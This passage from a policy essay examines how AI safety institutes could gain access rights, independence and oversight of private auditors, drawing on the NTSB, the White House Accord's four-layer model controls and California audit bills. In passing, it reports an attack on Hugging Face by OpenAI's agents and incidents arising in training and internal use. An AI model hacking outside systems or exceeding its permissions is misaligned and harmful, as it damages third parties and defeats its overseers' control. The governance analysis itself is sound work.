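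Findings also need consequences. Khan points out that publicity and later lawsuits are enough for many failures but cannot undo a catastrophe.

Most arguments for keeping safety institutes advisory concern penalties and bans. They apply much less to a right of access, particularly if the law limits what the government can do with the information.

### Lessons from an accident investigator

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. It can subpoena records and witnesses, and it publishes its findings. It has no power to punish, so it cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. When it sends a recommendation to the transport secretary, the secretary must reply within 90 days and explain any refusal.

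The law encourages cooperation by keeping the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages. Manufacturers and airlines supply engineers to help with investigations, but the board does not let them send lawyers, and it keeps control of the findings.

Even investigators with legal powers can struggle to get information. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight. Two months later Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, told the Senate that Boeing had not named the employees who worked on such panels. Boeing supplied names the same day. In June the board cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation because the company had shared details with reporters. AISI could also complain to Parliament, but unlike the board, it could not issue a subpoena if the complaint failed.

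The comparison with the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) fails in several ways. The NTSB usually starts with an accident and physical evidence, while a safety institute tries to find a danger before anyone has used the model. Aviation became safer partly by learning from many crashes, which would be an unacceptable way to learn about engineered pathogens. The NTSB also works alongside the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves aircraft designs and can ground them. Britain's AISI and its American counterpart can warn their governments, but neither works alongside an equivalent regulator for frontier models.

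Amodei's comparison with the FAA has a different weakness. Aircraft inspectors work from detailed standards, such as how much load a wing must bear, but nobody has agreed on a pass mark for a model's hacking ability. The NTSB is a better guide to investigating incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, than to testing models before release.

### Independence from ministers

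Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the transport department in 1975 so that it could criticise other parts of government. Its five members serve five-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party. The law lets the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, but in May 2025 Trump dismissed the board's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

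Neither AISI nor the American centre has even this much protection. British ministers moved AISI to another department in 2026 without passing a law. The American centre's director lost his job within days, and its model evaluations stopped appearing. Ball also cites reports that the centre's staff were under a stop-work order for much of the period after Claude Mythos Preview appeared.

| Safeguard | What it would make harder | Main weakness |
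|---|---|---|
| Status in law | Closing the institute or changing its purpose by ministerial decision | A law may only permit an institute, as in South Korea |
| Fixed term for the director | Dismissal over an unwelcome finding | Works only if courts enforce it |
| Budget set for several years | Punishing the institute with a sudden cut | A later government can still cut it; a levy on developers would create a different dependence |
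| Duty to publish | Suppressing results | Officials may overuse exceptions for security |

A duty to publish would be the most useful safeguard, since it would also help outsiders notice when the others had failed. For example, the law could give an institute 30 days after a model's release to disclose that it had tested the model, summarise the main results, and say whether the developer had disagreed. A separate official with security clearance could check anything the institute left out.

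OpenAI's proposal would give the American centre permanent status and its own funding, but the director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior Cabinet-level official. This would increase the centre's influence more than its independence, because findings that embarrassed the administration would still pass through a politician's office.

Independence also has drawbacks. An institute that is more independent of ministers might receive less classified information from the intelligence agencies and have more trouble getting an urgent warning heard. Elected politicians should decide how much risk the public must accept, because voters can remove them. The institute therefore needs independence in deciding what to test and report more than in deciding how the government responds.

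A safety institute could have legally protected independence while remaining part of government. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch belongs to the Department for Transport, but the law protects the independence of its investigations.

### Private auditors

Some of the work could go to private companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

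1. The company monitors its models and controls them, including against unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary. It creates no government-appointed auditor and sets no common testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, so they will help decide what their own auditors look for. The Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". That fairly describes the enforcement, although a good auditor may still find faults that the company missed.

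On 9 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. An early version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and allowed the public to report misconduct by auditors. An early version of SB 813 had the state designate private bodies to certify models, and gave certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Such protection would encourage developers to join, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

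Another option is to place outside evaluators inside the companies. Amodei proposed this in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could watch training and internal use, where several of the summer's incidents began, instead of getting access to a nearly finished model for a few weeks.

Embedded AI evaluators may also become too close to the companies that host them. The FAA lets some Boeing employees carry out certification work on its behalf. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, a congressional investigation found that some of these employees had failed to pass important information to the FAA. Unlike the Boeing employees, embedded AI evaluators would not work for the company they evaluate, but they would still need a right to report outside the company without its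 permission.

### Who would check the auditors?

An auditor that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic calls the search for a lenient evaluator "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on the rigour of their published reasoning. Agencies could then assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, at least in high-stakes cases. A common industry fund could pay them, so that no evaluator depended on one client. These measures go well beyond the accord, and beyond Illinois' audit requirement, which lets developers hire their own auditors.

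Few firms are qualified to do assessments yet. OpenAI wants the American centre to certify assessors and give grants to new ones. Khan doubts that this is the best starting point. She compares it with FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, which uses private assessors because the government could not handle so many applications. There are only about five frontier developers, so government staff could do the assessments directly, and probably sooner. Private firms would become more useful if the number of models grew.

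An institute's technical knowledge would suit it to accrediting auditors. *AISIs’ Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts at a 2024 workshop suggested institutes could coordinate outside evaluators as well as test models themselves. But an institute that also tested models, wrote the standards and funded new auditors would be accrediting firms that it had helped create and that might criticise its work.

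Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a better division of work for Britain. AISI would help set the technical requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service, the national body that already checks laboratories and inspectors, would certify the firms that met them. The same division could work for audits of frontier developers. AISI could also repeat a sample of the auditors' tests and publish any large differences, but it would need access to the same models.
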